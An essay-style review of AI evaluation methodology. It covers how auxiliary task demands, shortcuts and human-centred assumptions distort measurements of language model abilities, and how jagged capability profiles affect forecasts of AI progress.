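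Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of extra demands by testing the same knowledge in two ways. They used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", many of them from BLiMP, the grammar test used in research on child-sized training data. In one test, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and had it answer 1 or 2. In the other, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, which is the usual BLiMP method. To answer the question, a model has to understand the instruction and match the numbers to the sentences as well as know the grammar.

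Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models generally did better when the researchers compared probabilities than when they asked the question. In two of the five model families, asking produced scores close to guessing, although the probabilities showed that the models could tell many of the pairs apart.

They had also predicted that the gap would be wider for less capable models, just as confusing instructions do more harm to a three-year-old than to an adult. They tested this on four tasks. Larger models had a significantly smaller gap on three of them: grammar, predicting the last word of a passage and completing patterns of digits. The result was unclear on the fourth, trick questions such as what a coat costs if a chair costs $10 more and the pair comes to $13. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the less demanding methods also revealed abilities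 earlier in training.

An extra demand may come from something no human test-taker would notice. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Software splits the digits into tokens before the model receives them, often starting from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. If two numbers have different lengths, their hundreds and thousands then do not line up. Splitting the digits from the right can greatly improve a model's arithmetic, even though the addition problem is the same.

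### Nested sentences

Unequal instructions can also distort a comparison between people and machines. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red." The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", even though "cabinets" is closer. The researchers checked whether each model gave a higher probability to "holds" than to "hold".

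Without the words "near the cabinets", the models made almost no mistakes on that verb. With those words included, they got the verb wrong more than half the time when "man" was singular and the nouns around it were plural. People in an earlier Italian experiment had done better than chance on such sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at processing nested structure.

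Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He added example sentences to the prompts for two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that, with two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost every structure. The two examples contained less information than the instructions people had received. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people might not have been above chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

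Chinchilla was larger than GPT-2, so the better results did not come entirely from the examples. But both Chinchilla models improved further with eight examples, which shows that orienting the models to the task mattered. The case also complicates Hu and Frank's advice, because Lakretz and colleagues had compared probabilities, the method with fewer demands, and still underestimated what language models could do. Nothing in a bare sentence indicates a grammar test, so a model's probabilities also reflect the careless English in its training data.

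### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A longer dispute concerns analogy problems, such as how "i j k l" should change if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e". Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

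Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on its familiarity with the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, scrambled the alphabet. Theirs begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, so if "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "b f z t" should change to "b f z n". Nobody could have seen this pattern often, but someone who understands the analogy should still find the answer.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of the test with 263 people and three GPT models. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did much worse. When the problems had an added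 complication, such as reversed letters, people and models both did poorly, with people scoring 36% and GPT-4 scoring 27%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabet tested counting as well as analogy. To find the next letter, a model has to locate each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. People can look back at the list. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to find positions, it was about as accurate as the people they tested.

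This supports the explanation but does not isolate the effect of counting. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when working without code, but it usually wrote out its reasoning at length when using code, and that alone might have helped. A cleaner experiment would list each letter's position for the model in the prompt, or let it reason at length without code.

Counting also cannot explain the rest of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on grids of digits with one cell missing. In one version they moved the gap, which had always been in the bottom right corner, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols.

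| | Original grid | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 could always say where the gap was in a simple grid, so it had understood the layout. In a test with stories, which like the grid task didn't involve counting letters, it picked the better of two analogies 89% of the time when that analogy came first and 61% when it came second.

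In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb's scrambled-alphabet problems to five newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 99% when the pattern involved neighbouring letters and 97% when it involved letters two places apart. People had averaged only 51.5% on the second version, which suggests that they don't find it easy. The weakest model, GLM-5.3, scored 29.5% on that version.

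The result shows that a language model can solve these problems very reliably, but it does not establish that GPT-4 had the ability in 2024, because the later model may have learned something GPT-4 had not. The scrambled alphabet had also been public for three years, so later models may have trained on discussions of it. Long and colleagues recommend testing other alphabets.

### Limits on computation

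A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. So if it has to answer at once, it may fail a problem that it could solve by writing out the steps, just as people fail at long multiplication without paper. On the scrambled alphabet with neighbouring letters, for example, GPT-5.4 was right 89% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 99% at its highest.

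A model can work through a problem without writing its steps in words. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. In one problem, it had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few passes the model rated "jars" more likely, and after more passes it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the question were the same both times.

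The argument over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in June 2025, centred on limits on computation. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made steadily longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten disks. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of failure, even though they had room for more. The researchers saw this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

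Alex Lawsen soon replied that the models had to print every move and that the longest solutions exceeded the output limit. If a move takes about ten tokens, then

15 disks: (2^15 − 1) × 10 ≈ 330,000 tokens

10 disks: (2^10 − 1) × 10 ≈ 10,000 tokens

The models had about 64,000 tokens. That limit explains failure at 15 disks, whatever the model's competence, but not failure at 10. Scoring may explain part of the failure at 10, because a single wrong move made the whole answer count as wrong. A solver with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right has only a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves that 10 disks require without an error.

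Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so the models could not have passed them. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly. The program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised, which weakens this evidence. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke, and it contained errors, but its points about output length and impossible puzzles were sound.

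Apple's study measured the extent of the weakness poorly, but one of its results holds up against these objections and shows that the weakness is real. A model that could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle requiring 31 moves failed a river-crossing puzzle requiring only 11, so the length of the solution cannot explain the failure. The Tower of Hanoi is much more common in textbooks and online, so the model may have depended on familiarity with the puzzle.

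### Interference between mechanisms

The last kind of auxiliary factor is inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like a clock face, so 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network first memorised its training examples. It then developed a method that works for any pair of numbers, but the memorised answers still affected its output, so it continued to do badly on new sums. Its test score rose only after further training removed the memorised answers.

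For a time, the network contained a correct method for addition but still failed addition tests. Another group found that fully trained networks can contain several methods for the same task, which may interfere with each other. Both experiments used small networks that only do modular addition, so they show that interference can happen but not how often it affects large language models. They are still unusually good evidence for hidden competence, because the researchers found the method itself rather than inferring it from test scores.

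### Mechanistic chauvinism

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, affects how we judge machines that succeed, not fail as in the cases above. It is the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it solves a problem in a non-human way, however well its solution works.

Their example is a network that learns a general method for adding numbers, different from the one children learn at school. If it gives the right answer for numbers it has never encountered, it can add. A system that looks up its answers in a table of memorised sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table. Even a table of every pair of numbers with up to eight digits, which would have 10^16 entries, would be useless for a sum involving a nine-digit number. Both systems differ from a person, so the table must be disqualified because its method fails in new cases, not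 because it differs from ours.

Models and people may process the nested sentences by different methods. Lappin reports an argument by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen that models surpass people on many linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to everything earlier in the text. People have a small working memory and must filter out what they do not need. If that is right, the models do track agreement, though in a way people cannot.

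Human thinking is the only clear example of thinking with language, and models learned from human writing, so one could argue that people are the only sensible yardstick. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they object to treating human features as requirements. For example, defining "reasoning" as something that involves neurons rules out computers without any experiment. They expect researchers to revise their categories as they learn more, and perhaps develop new ones that describe machines better than words borrowed from human psychology.

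How a system reaches its answers still matters for predicting what it will do next. Voudouris and colleagues note that many image classifiers identify objects largely by texture and other surface features. These classifiers can match people on ordinary photographs but fail on images with changes too small for people to see. An unfamiliar method is therefore a good reason to run more tests, but not to assume their results.

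### When to excuse a failure

A model's defenders can use these ideas to excuse any failure by saying that the question was badly worded, the time too short or the format unfair. If no result could count against a claim of competence, we learn nothing about the model from the claim.

Millière and Rathkopf reply that a supposed auxiliary factor must lower performance and must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. For example, being able to answer "1" or "2" to a question about grammar is separate from knowing grammar. They also think the most direct way to check is to look inside the network, as Nanda did, though they warn that researchers can find structures there that the network does not use.

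The first condition makes the idea testable. Anyone who blames an obstacle should name it, remove it and accept the result if the failure remains, as it did with Nim Chimpsky. Hu and Frank's work meets this standard because they predicted a pattern that might not have appeared, and it did not clearly appear on one of the four tasks. Webb and colleagues' explanation also led to a correct prediction, but it needs one excuse for the grids and another for the order of the stories. Each new excuse makes it more likely that GPT-4 was not very good at analogies.

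The second condition is harder to apply because help can supply part of the ability being tested, which is why a calculator is fair in a physics exam but not in an exam on long division. Whether GPT-4 should have had code for the scrambled alphabet depends on whether finding a letter's place is part of making the analogy, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

ARC-AGI-3, the test made of unfamiliar games, raises the same question at a larger scale. Players get no instructions and must work out even the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart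 But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The models changed between March and November, so the rise to 70.3% is no evidence that the earlier models had a hidden talent for the games. The remaining 29.7 points came from the setup, because the model was the same. Either the standard setup held back an ability that GPT-6.2 Astra already had, or the adapted setup did part of the task for it. The scores alone are not enough to tell which, so researchers would have to remove the adaptations one at a time and check whether a human player gets an equivalent of each, such as a clear view of the screen or a memory of earlier moves.

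The distinction may not matter to an employer at first. If a model makes mistakes in a firm's accounts because of how the invoices are laid out, the accounts are still wrong. But it matters when the employer decides what to do next, because a layout problem may take an afternoon to fix, while a model that doesn't understand accounts needs replacing.

### Shortcuts behind high scores

Test designers need to guard against overestimating machines as well as underestimating them. Mitchell argues that benchmark scores often exaggerate what models can do outside the test. The training data may have included the test questions, or similar ones whose answers the model adapted. Some benchmarks also contain accidental clues to the answers.

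She and her colleagues tested for such shortcuts with ConceptARC, a set of simple visual puzzles, each about one basic idea such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. They gave the puzzles to people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid.

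When their grids were correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70% of the time. In the other cases, the models' rule was either wrong or fitted the examples by accident. The models received each colour as a number, and some of their rules depended on the size of those numbers, which is irrelevant to the puzzle. Someone who looked only at the grids would have overestimated how well the models understood the ideas.

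The same study found that grading only the grids can also underrate the models' reasoning. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong because they had misjudged its dimensions. Asking for the rule made it possible to distinguish these visual errors from errors in reasoning.

Some researchers respond to shortcuts by refusing to treat behaviour as evidence of an ability unless theory gives a reason to expect it. They might require, for instance, that a system's words be connected to the world through experience. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, states this rule in terms of probabilities and argues that it absurdly implies that failing a test is evidence that a system has the required feature. Rushing recommends dropping the rule and letting good behaviour change people's theories about what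 produces it. That seems right, provided the tests are good enough to rule out shortcuts.

### Mitchell's principles for testing unfamiliar minds

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow their methods from people who study babies and animals, since neither can explain what they are thinking. In a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, she proposed six principles:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
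2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other explanations.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Ask what mechanism produces the answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and publish negative results.

She considers the second the most important and the most neglected. Her example is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

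In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. They made it bounce at the bottom instead, after the other character had pushed it down, and the babies preferred that character. The original team replied with new experiments that pointed to flaws in the altered version. In 2024, a repeat of the study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

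The sixth principle deserves more attention than it gets, because errors often reveal more than a total score. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* criticises both people who dismiss a model because it makes mistakes and people who defend it by saying that humans make mistakes too. The kinds of mistakes a model makes are more informative than the fact that it makes them. For example, some models that have learned that A is B cannot answer when asked what B is, which suggests that they store facts differently from people. Uneven strengths and weaknesses provide the same kind of evidence.

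Mitchell's approach is slow. The question about babies took 17 years, and in that time an AI company might release dozens of models. She says that researchers who report weaknesses often hear that their results are not worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. A finding about GPT-4 goes out of date, but a well-designed test can be reused. In 2026, Long and colleagues used the scrambled-alphabet problems that Hodel and West had devised three years earlier.

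## The argument that forecasts should drop human standards

A test designer who suspects that a test relies on human assumptions can change it and run it again. Forecasters cannot do this, because the systems they want to know about do not exist yet. They need some idea of which abilities machines will gain early and which late, and most people base theirs on experience with other people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in *The space of minds* (2025) that anyone who thinks about language models as if they were animals will misunderstand them. Combined with the conclusions that others draw for forecasting, the argument has five steps:

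1. Possible minds vary widely, and animal minds, including human ones, are a small part of the range.
2. Different pressures shaped language models and animals.
3. Models therefore gain abilities in a different order from people, and have a jagged profile, a mix of strengths and weaknesses that would be very unusual in one person.
4. What people find hard is therefore a poor guide to what machines will find hard.
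5. Forecasts that take people as the standard therefore go wrong.

### Possible minds and the pressures that shape them

Nearly everyone would accept that minds could differ from ours far more than animal minds differ from one another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that even human intelligence is less general than it seems. People regard their set of abilities, which includes walking, planning and recognising objects, as general because it covers most of what they need. But bats navigate by echoes far better than people do, and a computer needs little computation to play chess much better than any human champion.

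The wide range of possible machine minds is little help in predicting which kinds developers will build. Countless aeroplane designs are possible too, but the ones airlines buy look much alike. Forecasters need to know which kinds of minds current methods produce, so the argument depends on how training differs from evolution.

According to Karpathy, evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous world and to deal with allies and rivals. An animal faces many kinds of task, and failing at any of them can kill it, so evolution tends to remove glaring weaknesses. Language models are trained to imitate human text and then to earn rewards on sets of problems, and companies also select the versions that users like. This training and selection don't penalise failure at a task that nobody thought to include. Karpathy's example is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which many chatbots used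 to get wrong.

These differences are real, but Karpathy also mentions the main complication, that models learn from things people made. He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but says their human roots make the encounter "muddled and confusing". Human writing contains human categories, habits of reasoning and many mistakes, and a model has to pick up much of this to predict the writing well.

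Different pressures can also lead to similar results if the minds have to deal with the same world. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Huh and colleagues that, as networks trained for different purposes become more capable, they come to represent reality in the same way. Gröger and colleagues found much weaker evidence for this after correcting for the size of the models, though the networks still tended to represent the same things as most alike. So the difference between training and evolution is a good reason to expect unusual abilities, but we can't tell from it how unusual they will be.

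### Jagged profiles and Humanity's First Exam

Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this doesn't hold for AI. She describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days, and the new version mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Several models did much worse on the altered problems, although the arithmetic was the same.

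*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger test of 18 models on 544 easy questions, which most people can answer within a minute or two. The title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions that includes translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone (University of Sydney, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, 2026). One question in the First Exam shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

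The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Four people tried each original without tools, and the researchers kept it only if at least three answered correctly. They also required that at least one older model had got the question wrong. To measure consistency, they estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

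| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be consistent. Some drop is inevitable. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only

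0.97^16 ≈ 61%

of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while all the models together made only 11 mistakes on the other three versions. The models came from three companies, so their weaknesses are partly shared.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though only about 58% of the questions include a picture. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. An AI model sorted the errors into categories, but a second model attributed almost the same share to visual perception. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

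This is good evidence of a jagged profile, but the exam exaggerates how jagged the models are, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. The exam also does not show that the best models are worse than people at easy questions. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models managed on a single try. The comparison is rough, since people saw only the originals and nobody tested whether they could give 16 correct answers in a row. People also made mistakes that critics often associate with chatbots. One question the researchers considered was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

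Models gained their abilities in an order at least as strange as their errors. Babies understand that hidden objects still exist long before they can do arithmetic. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) argues that models acquire complex abilities without this early "core knowledge", and that making them larger may never supply it. The newer results suggest that models do gain simple abilities, but late. Claude Fable's consistency score on the vision questions rose from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Still, no child proves deep theorems before learning to count mugs reliably, whereas Claude had already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis when Kelly and colleagues published these scores.

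### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the best-known attempt to find a rule in this strange order. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. For example, choosing the winning move is easier for a chess robot than picking up the piece.

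Moravec's explanation was that evolution had spent a billion years refining the senses and movement, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People see and walk so well that these tasks seem easy, and reason so badly that reasoning seems harder than it is. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) makes this idea measurable. If evolution has highly refined an ability, such as walking across a room, people should differ little in it. Tasks in which people differ widely, such as mathematics, should therefore be easier for machines. The index also accounts for how much data exists about a task and how hard the skill is to put into words.

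The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox properly. A test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and compare the ratings. Instead, researchers discuss the tasks that interest them, which come from two of the four possible groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
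|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright a picture is | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

A program that measures brightness attracts little interest, and serious researchers seldom work on problems where they expect no progress. The remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ, such as soccer and web search. Anyone who considers only these will conclude that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

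This objection also applies to the finding in Humanity's First Exam that people and models tended to do best on different kinds of question. On 315 candidate questions, people were least accurate in the mathematical and algorithmic group, at 76%, and most accurate in vision, at 84%. On the final set of original questions, the 18 models averaged 98% in the first group and 83% in vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between the human and machine rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Moravec would have expected this, but the correlation might be quite different across all tasks, because every candidate question had to look simple to people and defeat at least one model.

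Narayanan also points out that the paradox did not predict the breakthrough in computer vision around 2012, when networks suddenly became good at recognising objects. The main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book.

Some visual tasks remained hard for machines. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each checked to make sure people can answer it. The best of eight models answered only 65.6% of them, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5, so this gap may have narrowed. Recognising an object and searching a picture for details seem to be very different problems for a machine, though people find both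 easy.

The claim that reasoning is easy for machines has a similar weakness. Narayanan notes that early reasoning programs worked only in closed worlds with fixed rules. He suspects that how well machines reason depends on whether answers can be checked quickly and accurately. A chess program can get immediate feedback on millions of games, but nobody can give such feedback on millions of legal arguments. Narayanan also doubted that AI reasoning would become superhuman. In mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against that view, but it fits his explanation because a computer could check it.

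Moravec's paradox has therefore held up fairly well as a warning not to assume that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. But it is a poor rule for predicting the order in which machines will gain abilities. The amount of data and the ease of checking answers look like better guides. These two factors explain both the success in mathematics and the early progress in recognising labelled photographs, without reference to how long ago an ability evolved.

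### When people and models find the same things hard

Within a single kind of task, how hard a question is for people usually helps predict a model's errors, so human difficulty is not useless as a guide. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They estimated how hard each question was for people, using measures such as the number of digits to carry in a sum. The models nearly always made more mistakes on questions that were harder for people.

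But the models made mistakes on even the easiest questions. A model might add 50-digit numbers correctly and then fail at 3,913 + 92. GPT-4 improved on the previous model mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. When a question was too hard, early models often failed to give a proper answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers frequently missed the mistakes. These models are old, and none of them used the long reasoning that is now standard.

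Newer work mostly finds the same partial overlap. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles that had each received three human judgments. One model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people got wrong every time, and the researchers found no single reason for its success.

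Two studies of confusing sentences found that models can even become more like people as they get larger. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compared how difficult seven types of sentence were for people and models, and found that the order was generally closer to the human one in larger models. The orders differed mainly on garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which mislead the reader at first and were harder for the models than the other types. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) found that larger models also matched people better on the difficulty of individual sentences.

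Other results show limits to the overlap between what people and models find difficult. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles in which solvers find words that fit spelling constraints. More than 83% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed each of them 98% of the time. Puzzle difficulty was also more similar between models than between any model and people, although the study measured the two kinds of similarity somewhat differently. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combined results on the automatic marking of short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed and how well models performed. It suggests that human markers disagree when an answer or the marking scheme is ambiguous, whereas models' errors often come from children's unusual spelling.

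Humanity's First Exam also seems to show no link within its final set. The models averaged 89% on questions that all four people had solved and 93% on those that three had solved. This is weak evidence, because four people are too few to separate easy questions from slightly harder ones. If 90% of people can solve a question, exactly three out of four will do so

4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 29%

of the time just by chance.

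How hard people find a task is a useful guide to how hard a model will find it within many kinds of task, but an unreliable one between kinds. This is probably because tasks of the same kind often differ in ways that matter to any solver, as when a longer sum gives more chances to make a mistake. Whether adding numbers is harder than counting mugs, however, depends largely on what the solver's senses and training have prepared it for. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect a model to do two-hour programming tasks before two-week ones, but has much less reason to expect it to count mugs before it can program.

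### How alien machine minds might be

Some researchers think machine minds will be more deeply alien than a jagged profile suggests. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "alien." Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes advanced AI as an "alien mind" because it comes from a process very unlike biological evolution and because no single scale can rank it against people. A system might exceed people in some respects and be different in others. This is close to Karpathy's view, and the evidence of uneven abilities supports it.

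A model could also be alien in its goals, or in the ideas it produces. Pierucci and colleagues mention work on an "alien space of science", made up of sound research directions that existing scientists are unlikely to think of. Such goals and ideas would still make sense to people once somebody explained them.

Their own, stronger proposal is that a model may rely on "xeno-representations", which capture distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might be able to find one inside the network, switch it on or off and measure how the model's behaviour changes, yet be unable to say what it represents.

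Part of their case is that an idealised network has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so people cannot describe them all. A network of just ten on-off units has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. Each yes-or-no property corresponds to a subset of those states, so there are 2^1,024, or about 10^308, possible properties, far more than people could ever name.

The same is true of ten light switches, so the calculation cannot show that a network has alien concepts. Almost all of those properties are arbitrary groupings that no useful program would rely on. Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is an open empirical question whether trained models use any indescribable distinctions, and they propose experiments to look for them.

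Even if the experiments succeed, the effect on forecasts may be small. People cannot imagine what echolocation is like for a bat, but they can measure how small an insect it can detect and how this changes with practice. Similarly, a forecaster can track a model's performance without understanding its concepts. Xeno-representations would matter more to someone trying to predict a new ability by looking inside the network, because the important pattern might not match any category they thought to search for.

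### Errors in both directions

Employers hiring people can take basic perception and reasoning for granted and concentrate on specialist skills. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) warn in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that AI provides "no safe common foundation" for such assumptions.

Suppose a law firm thinks there is an even chance that a candidate can do its work. Of the people who can do the work, 90% pass the bar exam, and of those who cannot, 10% pass. A pass then raises the chance that the candidate is suitable to

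0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

A model that has trained on thousands of legal texts may pass without being able to do the rest of the job. If 60% of unsuitable models pass, a pass raises the chance for a model only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

Suppose the candidate fails an easy puzzle instead. If 2% of suitable people and 40% of unsuitable people fail it, the chance that a person is suitable falls from 50% to about 5%. If 10% of suitable models and 40% of unsuitable models fail it, the chance for a model falls only to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a firm that applies human rates to models will overrate one that passes the exam and underrate one that fails the puzzle.

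People do seem to reason this way. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) found that people assume the tasks humans find hard are also hard for AI. People therefore read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans and its successes on tasks that are hard for them, which distorts their beliefs about its overall performance. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

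A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also solve multivariable calculus problems, but not simpler single-variable ones. A user who sees it solve the harder problems may trust it with all of calculus. The second model then makes more mistakes than the first, which the user trusts only with arithmetic.

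Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses to study how people generalise about what a model can do. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers used the responses to predict which questions people would entrust to various models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would give them, because a few good answers made people overconfident.

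These experiments concern existing models, but the same habit can distort forecasts. In Narayanan's examples, people who see machines excel at chess conclude that machines will soon run companies, and people who see robots struggle with laundry assume that robots will not threaten jobs for a long time. Both conclusions may turn out to be right, but neither is well supported by the observation behind it.

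The argument works against forecasts that infer one machine ability from another because the two go together in people, but not against every forecast based on people. Forecasts that use the brain to estimate resources have different problems. Cotra's date, for example, was too late mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and the human anchors had a smaller effect. Erdil's conditions for matching the brain make no assumption about which abilities will come first.

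### Forecasting thresholds instead of "human level"

If abilities arrive out of order, no single date marks the arrival of human-level AI. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends dropping the term. It argues that people differ widely in intelligence and that there is no reason why passing the median person should matter more than reaching an IQ of 95 or 126. The term also lets critics dismiss a powerful system because it cannot invent a new salsa recipe, or because it loses to the world's best player of some game, a standard by which no individual person has human-level intelligence either.

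The alternative is to forecast when AI will reach specific thresholds that have consequences, such as doubling the speed of AI research or carrying out a major cyberattack without help. Forecasters can then ask which abilities each threshold requires. A commenter on the post favoured a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who defines the important threshold as AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. Such a system would not need to compose music or understand art history.

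A simple calculation shows how far such a threshold can be from human level. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project ten times as fast as people, and cannot do the other 10% at all. The project then takes

0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1 = 0.19

of its original time, so it runs about five times as fast, although the AI still needs people. If AI could do only half the work, the project would run less than twice as fast, however quickly the AI did its half. What matters is how much of the project the AI's weaknesses affect, and a general comparison with people does not reveal this.

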